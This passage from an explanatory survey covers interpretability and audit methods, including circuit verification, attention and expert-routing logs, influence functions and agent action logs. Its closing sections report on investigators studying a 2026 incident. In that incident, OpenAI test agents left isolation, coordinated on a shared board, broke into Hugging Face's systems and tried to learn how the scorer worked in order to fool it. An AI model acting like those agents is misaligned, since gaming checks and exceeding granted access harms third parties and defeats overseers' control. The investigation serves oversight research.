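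*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that without *r*, when every neuron just passes on its total, the question becomes a linear programming problem, which computers can solve quickly. The bend in each neuron's response stops the effects of different inputs from just adding up, which makes a network more capable but also harder to check.

Verification software still works on some real networks. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used it to find circuits in image networks and prove that they match the full network's output to within a chosen amount. They join the network and a proposed circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use the software to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than that amount. The proof covers every small change to a given set of images, an infinite number of inputs. Circuits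 that researchers had checked only on sample images could stop matching the network after very small changes. But the proof does not extend to images unlike those in the set, and the experiments used standard test models from verification research, not language models.

### Sixteen circuits for one output

Even unlimited computing power would not guarantee a single explanation. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network with six parts and two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1, and 0 otherwise.

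| *a* | *b* | Part 1 | Parts 2 and 3, each | Parts 4 and 5, each | Part 6 | Network | Parts 2 and 4 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Part 1 copies *b*, parts 2 and 3 copy *a*, parts 4 and 5 detect whether *a* and *b* differ, and part 6 does nothing. Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network always outputs *b*.

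The six parts have 64 subsets, and 16 of them give the right output for every input. Five of these circuits have no unnecessary parts: part 1 alone, and the four pairs that combine part 2 or 3 with part 4 or 5. Part 1 is the smallest circuit and shares nothing with the pairs. It fully accounts for the intact network's output, but its size doesn't make it the true explanation, because it doesn't show what happens if part 2 fails. Removing part 2 from the full network changes the output to 1 whenever *a* and *b* differ.

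A circuit can also have several interpretations. For example, a neuron might output 1 when both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. It computes "and" if 1 means "true", but "or" if 0 means "true", because it outputs 0 whenever at least one input is 0. Examining this neuron alone cannot settle which interpretation is right.

Méloux and colleagues tested how common such ambiguity is in small networks that had learned logic functions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes their two exhaustive searches. In one, they found a circuit and then asked what algorithm it computed. In the other, they proposed an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Both searches found many perfect explanations: several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network's internal workings. The number of explanations grew dramatically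 with the size of the network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that exhaustive searches of this kind find incompatible explanations even in networks with random parameters. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon seemed to show responses to human emotions. Better statistics could correct that mistake. But when several explanations pass the same tests, more data from those tests cannot distinguish between them, so the paper recommends more targeted interventions. In the six-part example, removing the parts one at a time from the full network shows that the first five affect the output and the sixth does not.

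### Multiple circuits in larger networks

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect the same problem in large models. Suppose a model has 40 components, its answer depends on the sum of their contributions, and a million different sums are possible. The components have about a trillion subsets, so on average a million subsets share each sum. The model's preferred answer also usually leads the next by some margin, so a circuit only has to get the sum roughly right. The paper proves that circuits with little overlap can therefore reproduce the same behaviour. Testing more prompts makes such coincidences rarer, but they become more common as the number of components grows, and large models have a great many.

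The theorem does not establish how often this happens with a particular answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured this in language models from three families by testing every subset of the groups of neurons that a researcher would present as the cause of an answer. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is mildly reassuring for published examples if, as seems likely, researchers tend to choose prompts the model answers confidently.

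Separately trained networks can also do the same task with different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks that track, without error, whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones. To find where each network stores this information, the researchers swapped in activations from a different sequence and checked whether the output changed to match. The smallest set of neurons that passed this test more than 90% of the time contained two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The researchers also tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small, on the same task about names that Wang and colleagues had used. Testing every subset was feasible only because there were so few heads.

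Several correct explanations need not be a problem if they agree on everything that matters. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that two explanations can differ just because one mixes the same internal quantities differently or includes an extra quantity that has no effect. Hu and colleagues cite evidence of this for sparse autoencoders, where individual features change from one training run to the next but the range of activation patterns they cover together is reproducible.

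Recent studies disagree about whether circuits are interchangeable in this way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that different-looking circuits computed identical functions in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that a careful analyst could defend, and found circuits that were not interchangeable. It gives the example of a company submitting such an explanation to a regulator. The company's choice of circuit would not matter if the circuits were equivalent, but if they are not, the company could honestly report a circuit that another competent analyst would not have found and that makes different predictions.

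### Proving how well a network works

An explanation can also shorten a proof about a network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no neuron block, and on average they were right for 99.92% of lists.

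The transformers attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the list 5, 20, 21, 19, the 21 gets about 73% of the attention, the 20 gets 21% and the 19 gets 6%, so the copied signal is strongest for 21.

The most obvious way to prove how often a transformer is right is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) lists. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the transformer works, and with ten numbers there would be about 10¹⁸ lists. Gross and colleagues used their explanation to find a shorter proof. Because the attention head averages what it copies, they could prove that a transformer gets a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other.

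Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by using more of the explanation, such as the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size.

| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid combinations of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
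| The same without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and gives a guarantee nearly as good. But it shows only that the transformers could be wrong on as many as about 790,000 lists, whereas they actually get about 13,000 wrong on average. It also does not identify which lists they get wrong.

A simple refinement doubles the last guarantee. Suppose one part of a network contributes *y* to the score of the right answer and another contributes 10 − *y*, where *y* can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 10. If we work out the worst case for each part separately, we get 0 for both, because we set *y* to 0 in one and 10 in the other. We can fix this by moving the −*y* to the first part before looking for the worst case, but we have to know that the two parts share *y*.

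Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally required more understanding and gave weaker guarantees. Among short proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was better for transformers that matched the simplified explanation more closely. A proof can therefore test an explanation, and more strictly than an ablation does, because it has to assume that the unexplained parts take the most harmful values possible. The ablation by Wang and colleagues instead replaced the heads outside their circuit with averages.

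### How small errors add up

This strictness becomes a problem in larger networks. For example, the right answer might lead by 5 points, while an explanation omits 100 small effects that can each add or subtract 0.1. If their signs are unrelated, the effects will mostly cancel and typically total about 1 point, so the network is almost always right. But a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for all 100 effects counting against the right answer, which would subtract 10 points and reverse the result.

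Gross and colleagues met this problem even in their tiny transformers. A simplified version of the table that controls attention had only a small error. When they simplified each of the tables of parameters that produce it, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Multiplying out the full tables would avoid this, but a short proof is meant to save that work. They still got a guarantee of 67.5% from a short proof that bounds the error with less computation. Even so, they suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. A complete explanation would then have to include all the details that happen to cancel.

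Later work extended the method to somewhat harder tasks. Earlier explanations of networks that add numbers and keep the remainder had left the neuron block as a black box. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained how its neurons do the calculation and supported the explanation with a formal proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that combine operations such as two successive shuffles of a few objects. It turned competing explanations into proofs, which is a useful way to choose between explanations that both sound right. Its own explanation gave better guarantees with shorter proofs, and it argued that the earlier ones had not fully accounted for the networks' behaviour.

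Each of these networks does a task with a precise definition of success, such as picking the largest of four numbers. A proof about a language model would need a similarly exact definition of, for example, a harmful reply to a medical question, and nobody can give one. This problem has to be solved before the length of the proof matters.

### Estimates as an alternative to proof

Gross and colleagues suggest calculating what is likely to happen instead of seeking worst-case guarantees. In the example of 100 small effects, an analyst who assumes that the signs are unrelated would estimate a total of about 1 and correctly expect the right answer to keep its lead. Such an estimate can be wrong, but here it is far closer to the true total than the worst case of 10.

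Such an estimate can also take less computation than testing. Suppose a neuron's total follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the neuron turns negative totals into zero. A formula immediately gives its average activation as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06, and reducing that error to 0.006 would take 10,000 inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates the average output of whole networks with random parameters from those parameters, using less computation than sampling. It is still unknown whether this is possible for narrow or very deep networks, and trained networks are an open challenge.

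Training creates correlations between neurons, which cause errors in calculations that assume the neurons are independent. Suppose a neuron fires only when twenty others fire together, and each of those fires on half of all inputs. If the twenty were independent, the neuron would fire on about one in a million inputs. If training has made all twenty respond to the same word, which appears in half of all inputs, the neuron fires on half of all inputs.

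According to the paper, estimates for trained networks, and for networks deliberately built to mislead the estimate, will probably need information about how training went. Developers could record this information, but an outside auditor who has only the finished parameters could not reconstruct it.

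## Records of what a network reads inside itself

An access log lists what a system read and when, but not what it computed from that input. Auditors who cannot fully explain a network's answer can still log some of what went into it. While a model runs, software can record its attention weights, which show which positions in the text each attention head read. In a mixture-of-experts model, it can also record which sub-networks processed each token. No such log exists for the training text behind an answer, so researchers who want one have to reconstruct it.

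### Attention weights

An attention head's weights depend on how well its query matches the keys. If *q* is the query at the current position, *k*ⱼ the key at position *j* and *d* the number of entries in each list, the weight on position *j* is

*a*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ/√*d*)

where Σᵢ adds up the same expression for every position the head can read. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, *v*:

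output = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …

An attention head can put most of its weight on one position and still get most of its output from another. Suppose a head can read two positions, with scores of 2.2 and 0 before exponentiation. The exponentials are 9.03 and 1, so the weights are about 0.9 and 0.1. If the value at the first position is 0.1 and the value at the second is 5, their contributions are 0.09 and 0.5, so the second position supplies about 85% of the output. Similarly, many heads in real models put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is, and take very little from it.

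Logging the weight times the value would fix this problem, but the log would still identify only the position a head reads, not the information it collects there. After the first layer, the running sum at each position contains information from earlier positions. In "The bar bent because it was thin", a late head that reads the position of "thin" may be collecting information about the bar that an earlier head put there. In the GPT-2 small circuit, the weights alone would not have shown that some heads passed on a name's location and not the name itself.

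For a text of 1,000 tokens, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small produce about 72 million attention weights, so someone looking for a head that fits a favourite explanation will probably find one.

Researchers debated this in 2019, when attention weights were a popular way to explain a network's decisions. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace objected to the practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied classifiers, which read a whole text and sort it into categories. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) recounts their finding that changing the attention weights often had little effect on the prediction. This can happen because different weights can produce the same output. If three positions have values of 1, 2 and 3, a head outputs 2 whether it puts all its weight on the middle position or splits it evenly between the other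 two.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text. A trained network has to compute its weights for all texts from one set of parameters, and might be unable to produce those alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be worth having even if it isn't the only one possible.

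The argument has never been settled, and most of the early evidence came from classifiers rather than models that write text. But the two sides were partly defending different claims. Jain and Wallace gave good reasons not to infer from a word's large attention weight that the word caused the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended the weaker claim that the weights can still be informative. Researchers who study circuits now commonly treat a head's attention as a clue to what it does and then intervene to check.

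### How much an expert log can hold

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router gives each sub-network, or expert, a score by multiplying the running sum by a table of parameters. The few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. A routing log lists which experts ran for each token at each layer.

An expert that is not on the router's list for a token at a given layer contributed nothing to that token at that layer. For experts on the list, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that the router only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, and the expert's output may be close to zero.

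DeepSeek-R1, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, chooses 8 experts out of 256. The number of possible choices is

(256 × 255 × … × 249) / (8 × 7 × … × 1) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁴

which is about 2⁴⁹, so the log can hold at most about 49 bits per layer and token. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) The state that the router reads consists of 7,168 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 114,688 bits, or about 2,400 times as much. Both figures are upper limits, since some choices of experts are more common than others and many of the numbers in the state are related.

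Even so, 49 bits per layer is a lot compared with the text. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, and the log has an entry for every mixture-of-experts layer. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a network to reconstruct text from expert selections. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. Adding noise to the selections made recovery harder but did not prevent it. They conclude that companies should handle these logs as carefully as the text. An auditor gains less from this than an eavesdropper does, because the auditor usually has the text already and wants to know what the model did with it.

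### What the experts do

An expert log would be much more informative if each expert specialised in something known, such as chemistry or punctuation. Studies from 2025 and 2026 reach different conclusions about whether experts specialise in this way.

In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested whether routing depends on meaning. They gave DeepSeek-R1 about a thousand pairs of sentences that shared a word, which had the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others. They measured how far the overlap between the experts chosen in the two sentences exceeded chance, since two random choices of 8 experts from 256 share 0.25 experts on average. The overlap was lower when the meanings differed. This gap was larger than in two older Mixtral models, but that might be because those models have only 8 experts per layer.

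*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which uses very small experts, reports that 86% of the experts chosen for the same token differed between contexts. But the routing also separated tokens by grammatical class, so it did not depend only on topic.

Other results suggest that topic matters less. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, examined three models on a benchmark covering many academic subjects. In every subject, a small "standing committee" of experts received most of the routing. These experts seemed to handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts seemed to handle subject knowledge. Much of the log would therefore look similar for a law question and a chemistry question.

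Herbst and colleagues think that experts do narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, but Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, think that each expert does many unrelated tasks. For each expert in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted whether the router would choose it, and sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. All 20 would fall into one group if the expert had a single subject, and into about 16.6 groups if they were chosen at random. The average was 11.3 groups, so a typical expert's features are only somewhat more alike than random ones.

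Training may be one reason for this. Developers usually penalise a model for using some experts much more than others. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to avoid the penalty.

The two findings may be compatible. Herbst and colleagues looked for text on which an expert had a large effect, while Lasy and colleagues looked for features that predict its selection. An expert could be selected for many kinds of text but have a large effect on only one of them, and the log would record every selection the same way.

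Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) explain in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that tokens with similar states must get similar router scores, because the router only multiplies the state by a table. In the five models they tested, tokens with very different states sometimes got similar scores too. If the router sends two tokens to different experts, we can therefore infer that their states differed, but we can infer very little if it sends them to the same experts. In deeper layers, texts on unrelated subjects sometimes used nearly identical experts while the model was processing the prompt.

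The same expert can also do different work on different inputs. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that the neurons that matter inside an expert vary with the subject, more than routing alone could explain. The model's answer isn't enough to work out the route either. *Router Drift Control* (2026) describes how two experts that produce the same output for a token can replace each other without changing the model's probabilities.

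### Searching the training text for matches

A network keeps only its parameters after training, so it does not look anything up in its training text when it answers. Researchers can search that text for passages that match the answer, or estimate how the answer would have changed if a document had been left out of the training text.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a tool for the first approach. It works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training text is public. For the largest of these models, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens for passages that appear word for word in the model's answer.

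The search is fast because the text has an index in dictionary order. For every position in the text, the index has an entry that starts there and runs to the end. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the entries for the word "banana" are, in order, *a*, *ana*, *anana*, *banana*, *na* and *nana*. Someone searching for "nab" would look between *na* and *nana*, and the longest match, here "na", must be with one of these neighbours. A computer can find the right place among 4.6 trillion entries in about 42 steps by repeatedly halving the list.

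The answers in Liu and colleagues' speed test averaged 458 tokens. For an answer of that length, OLMoTrace keeps the 23 matches least likely to occur by chance, based on how common their tokens are, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about four and a half seconds.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the documents from 0 to 3 for relevance to the conversation. The top document scored 1.82 on average, and the top five scored 1.50. These moderate scores measure only whether a document is on the right topic. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer. For example, when OLMo solved a mathematics competition problem, its calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10 also appeared in the training text. The match would be the same whether OLMo had memorised that line or worked it out.

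If a complete index contains no match, we can rule out that the model copied a passage exactly, but not that it copied the passage and changed a few names. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of 7 tokens but much worse on passages longer than 15.

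### Estimating the effect of a document

Influence functions estimate how much the loss on an answer would rise if one document had been missing from training. The formula is

rise in loss ≈ (1/*n*) *g*ₐ · *H*⁻¹*g*

where *n* is the number of training documents. The list *g* contains the slope of the loss on the document with respect to each parameter, and *g*ₐ contains the same for the answer. *H* is a table that describes how the average training loss curves around the trained parameters.

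Calculating *H*⁻¹*g* means solving equations of the same form as *K u* = *f* for the steel bar. Removing a document acts like a small force on the parameters, *H* acts as the stiffness, and the solution is how far the parameters move.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its training data are 100 numbers with an average of 3. If its loss on a number *y* is ½(θ − *y*)², training sets θ to 3, and *H* is 1. For a training number of 6, the slope of the loss is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing that number will change θ by −3/100, or −0.03. The exact change is −0.0303. For an answer of 5, the slope is 3 − 5 = −2, so the formula predicts that the same removal will raise the loss by (−2 × −3)/100 = 0.06. The exact rise is 0.061.

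For a network with a billion parameters, *H* would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. A common method called K-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its part of *H* with two much smaller tables. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to two million.

The formula also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, but in real networks the parameters can move in many directions without affecting the loss. The equations then have no unique solution, just as the equations for the bar had none until the wall held one end in place. The usual remedy is to add a little stiffness in every direction, which holds the parameters near their trained values. As Barez and colleagues explain, the result then estimates the effect of slightly adjusting the trained model rather than the effect of retraining it without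 the document.

Even a perfect estimate of one document's effect can be misleading. If the training text contains two copies of an article, removing just one might change almost nothing, even if removing both would change the answer. The network with two paths to the same answer had the same problem.

Influence functions can still find connections that a search for matching words would miss. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model translated an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. One of the most influential training texts was about a singer's career, but it consisted of English sentences, each followed by a Chinese translation.

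### Testing influence functions

A direct test of a document's influence requires retraining the model without it many times, because random details of training also change the result. In *LoRIF* (2026), testing 50 training examples on GPT-2 small took 2,550 training runs. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies have found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effects of changing a language model's training data.

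In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used a test that needs less computation. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact and trained one model on the whole corpus and another on a copy without the sentences that contained it. They kept only the questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since these probably depended on the missing sentences. They then checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores contained the pattern or fact. The table gives the best result from three versions of the method, for their largest models.

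| What the model had to get right | Share of the top ten containing the pattern or fact |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | At most 51% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | At most 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| A fact, such as the capital of Poland | 35% in a mixed corpus, 26% in Wikipedia |

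Some of the remaining sentences were reasonable results. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, does not contain "himself", but it could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". The results for facts are harder to defend. With K-FAC, 66% of the top ten sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

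An ordinary keyword search found the "himself" sentences every time, though it did worse than influence functions on facts and on two of the other patterns. For "himself" and "anymore", the influence scores were useful only when the researchers compared the right sentence with a wrong one, which required knowing the right answer in advance. The models were small, and the team trained each only once. On this evidence, influence functions are a reasonable way to find documents worth examining, but a company should not use them alone to decide which author to pay or blame for an answer.

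### One record, many computations

Suppose a log shows that part of a network read the numbers 2 and 2 and output 4. The part might have added them, multiplied them, or raised one to the power of the other. A second entry, with 3 and 5 as inputs, would distinguish between these three rules, but other rules would still fit both entries. The expert log leaves far more possibilities open. A state in DeepSeek-R1 can hold 114,688 bits and the log at most 49, so an average selection of experts is compatible with more than 2¹¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ states.

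It is easier to rule out an explanation than to confirm one. If a part of the network never read an input, directly or through another part, its output cannot have depended on that input, whatever rule it followed. To rule out the use of a patient's postcode, a hospital could have software force every attention head in every layer to give the postcode's tokens zero weight when reading from any later position. The postcode then cannot affect the recommendation except through the number of tokens it takes up, and the hospital can be sure of this without knowing how the model chose the treatment. The model could still guess where the patient lives from the name of a doctor's surgery elsewhere in the notes. If the hospital only logs the weights and finds that some heads read the postcode, it won't know whether the postcode affected the recommendation.

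## Logs of the files, data and tools a system used

Many language models now run inside software that lets them open files, search the web, run programs and send messages. The software feeds each result back to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Developers call such a system an agent. All of the agent's actions pass through ordinary software outside the network, so a developer can log them without understanding the network. Log entries are also easier to read than attention weights or expert routing, because they refer to things people have names for, such as files.

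### What to record

Suppose a company gives an agent a programming task in a folder of files, and an automatic scorer will mark the result. A useful log might look like this:

| Time (UTC) | Action | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Run starts | Model version and full instructions |
| 09:00:20 | Lists the folder | The names task.txt, score.py and answers.txt |
| 09:00:45 | Opens task.txt | Full text |
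| 09:02:10 | Opens score.py | Full text |
| 09:06:30 | Searches the web for ways to sort dates | The query and the five pages it returned |
| 09:11:05 | Runs its program | The command and the error message |
| 09:14:40 | Messages another agent | Full text and recipient |
| 09:20:00 | Submits its program | Full text |

The model version matters because a newer version may act differently on the same instructions. The log keeps the text of files and web pages as well as their names, because someone may edit the text later. It should also include failed attempts, such as trying to open a locked file. The second row is easy to overlook, but without it nobody could tell whether the agent left answers.txt closed or never came across it.

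### From a sequence to an explanation

An investigator first puts the events in order, because an agent cannot use information before receiving it. If the agent had by 09:05 written a clever method for sorting dates, that method did not come from the web pages that arrived at 09:06:30. The agent might have learnt it in training, which leaves no entry in this log.

The next step is to compare explanations. In this log, the agent opened the scoring code but not the answer file. It may have wanted to understand the scorer, or it may have wanted the answers. ("Wanted" is shorthand here for the aim that best predicts what the agent will do.) Suppose an agent that wanted to understand the scorer would produce this pattern 60% of the time. One that wanted the answers would produce it only 10% of the time, perhaps because it hoped to find them inside the scoring code. Bayes' rule gives the effect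 on the odds:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the log under the first explanation / probability under the second)

If the investigator began with even odds that the agent wanted to understand the scorer, the odds are now 1 × 0.6/0.1, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of about 86%.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the log were only twice as likely under the first explanation, the probability would be 67%. A real investigator might estimate the numbers by watching how agents with known instructions behave.

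The investigator may also have overlooked an explanation. Perhaps the agent routinely opens every program it finds, and answers.txt is not a program. Suppose this habit would also produce the pattern 60% of the time, and all three explanations were equally likely at the start.

| Explanation | Probability before | Probability of this log | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to understand the scorer | 33% | 60% | 46% |
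| Wanted the answers | 33% | 10% | 8% |
| Opens every program | 33% | 60% | 46% |

The log still counts against the second explanation, but the probability of the first has fallen from 86% to 46% without any change to the entries. The investigator cannot separate the first explanation from the third by studying this log more closely. If the investigator thought routine was three times as likely as curiosity about the scorer before reading the log, it would still be three times as likely afterwards.

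More logs of the same kind would not help with that either. Two independent runs with this pattern would raise the odds against the second explanation from 6:1 to 36:1, but the first and third would remain equally likely. If one agent opened the scoring code because another had told it to, the two runs are not independent, and the second adds much less evidence.

### Running the case again

The investigator can separate the two remaining explanations by changing one item and running the agent again. Suppose the folder also contains calendar.py, a program unrelated to the task, and that an agent that habitually opens every program would open it 90% of the time, while one interested in the scorer would open it 30% of the time. If the agent leaves it closed, the result favours interest in the scorer by 0.7/0.1, or 7 to 1.

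A rerun can differ from the original even if the investigator changes nothing. The software usually picks each token partly at random. Even if it is set to always pick the most likely token, rounding may cause differences. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A busy server may group its calculations differently from one run to the next, and if two tokens are almost tied, the difference in rounding can change which one is picked.

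One different token in a rerun can lead to a different search, which can change the rest of the run. Even if each token had a one in a thousand chance of changing, a 500-token reply would come out identical about 61% of the time. Web pages and other agents may also have changed since the first run.

A single rerun is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an agent opens the scoring code in 60% of runs, whether or not its instructions mention a score. An investigator who deletes the mention and reruns the case once has a 40% chance of seeing the agent leave the code closed, and might wrongly conclude that the mention had caused the agent to open it. Twenty runs with the mention and twenty without would give much stronger evidence. If the agent opened the code in twelve of the first group and three of the second, a difference that large would arise less than 1% of the time if the mention had no effect.

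### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which serves as proof of success. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

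OpenAI allowed three outsiders to study the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They had a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions, the results and its written reasoning, which is more than an access log would contain.

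The copy of the board had 1.2 million entries, about 87% of which were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. When the fragments were put back together, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

The investigators could often work out what an agent knew at a given time by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. For example, at 21:13 on 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, where others could leave it messages. About five hours later a second agent did the same. The investigators believe the second agent had the idea independently, because its written reasoning described a mailbox as a new convention. The order of events alone would have suggested copying. They count a later agent, which inspected an existing mailbox and then made its own, as the first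 clear case of copying they found.

The investigators also had to decide why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

Their best evidence is that the agents already had a way to get the answers. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They wanted to learn about the scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not set up this check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag.

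An access log alone would have shown that the agents had the right answer and kept working for days, but not the mistaken belief that explains why. The investigators knew about the belief because the agents had written it down, and even written reasoning may leave out what mattered. An access log also doesn't record whether an agent ignored a file it read, or what it worked out between two actions.

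The investigators also tried to measure motives by having another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other attempts. These counts hardly distinguish the two explanations, because most agents showed both interests. When required to choose a primary motive, the model chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30.

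Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail. They also warn that the two motives often overlapped, since an agent might want records of other attempts to learn about the scorer. Some agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful. The 100 agents are also not independent evidence, because they read the same board and 25 joined at least partly because another agent had given them a job. The counts are therefore less persuasive than the fact that agents could already produce the flags.

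The investigators could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Rerunning it might have settled more questions, such as whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if OpenAI had told them that no one would check how they got their flags. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators of such incidents to ask whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. Both questions were outside the agreed scope of this investigation.

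### Missing, misdated and false entries

The first records that investigators receive may be a poor sample. OpenAI initially gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators picked messages about the attack from the board and found that the transcripts of most of the agents that wrote them were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected simply because the agent had used the main board between 7 and 13 July.

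The investigators tested this larger set with 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them, and another six to what was probably the right agent. This is a good way to estimate how much a log leaves out, because it compares two records of the same events. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action could plausibly be between 86% and 97%.

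Some activity was missing because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset, which erased the latest part of the transcript and of the agent's memory. One agent found messages on the board that it had evidently sent but had no memory of. Other gaps remain unexplained, including one that began around 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators looked for places where an agent had happened to see the time, and estimated the rest from these. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 of the known times and estimated them from their neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so the typical error for the other actions is probably larger. An error of hours can make an effect appear to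 come before its cause. One agent seemed to have tampered with its transcript before the message board existed, and the investigators now think the time was wrong or they had misread the event.

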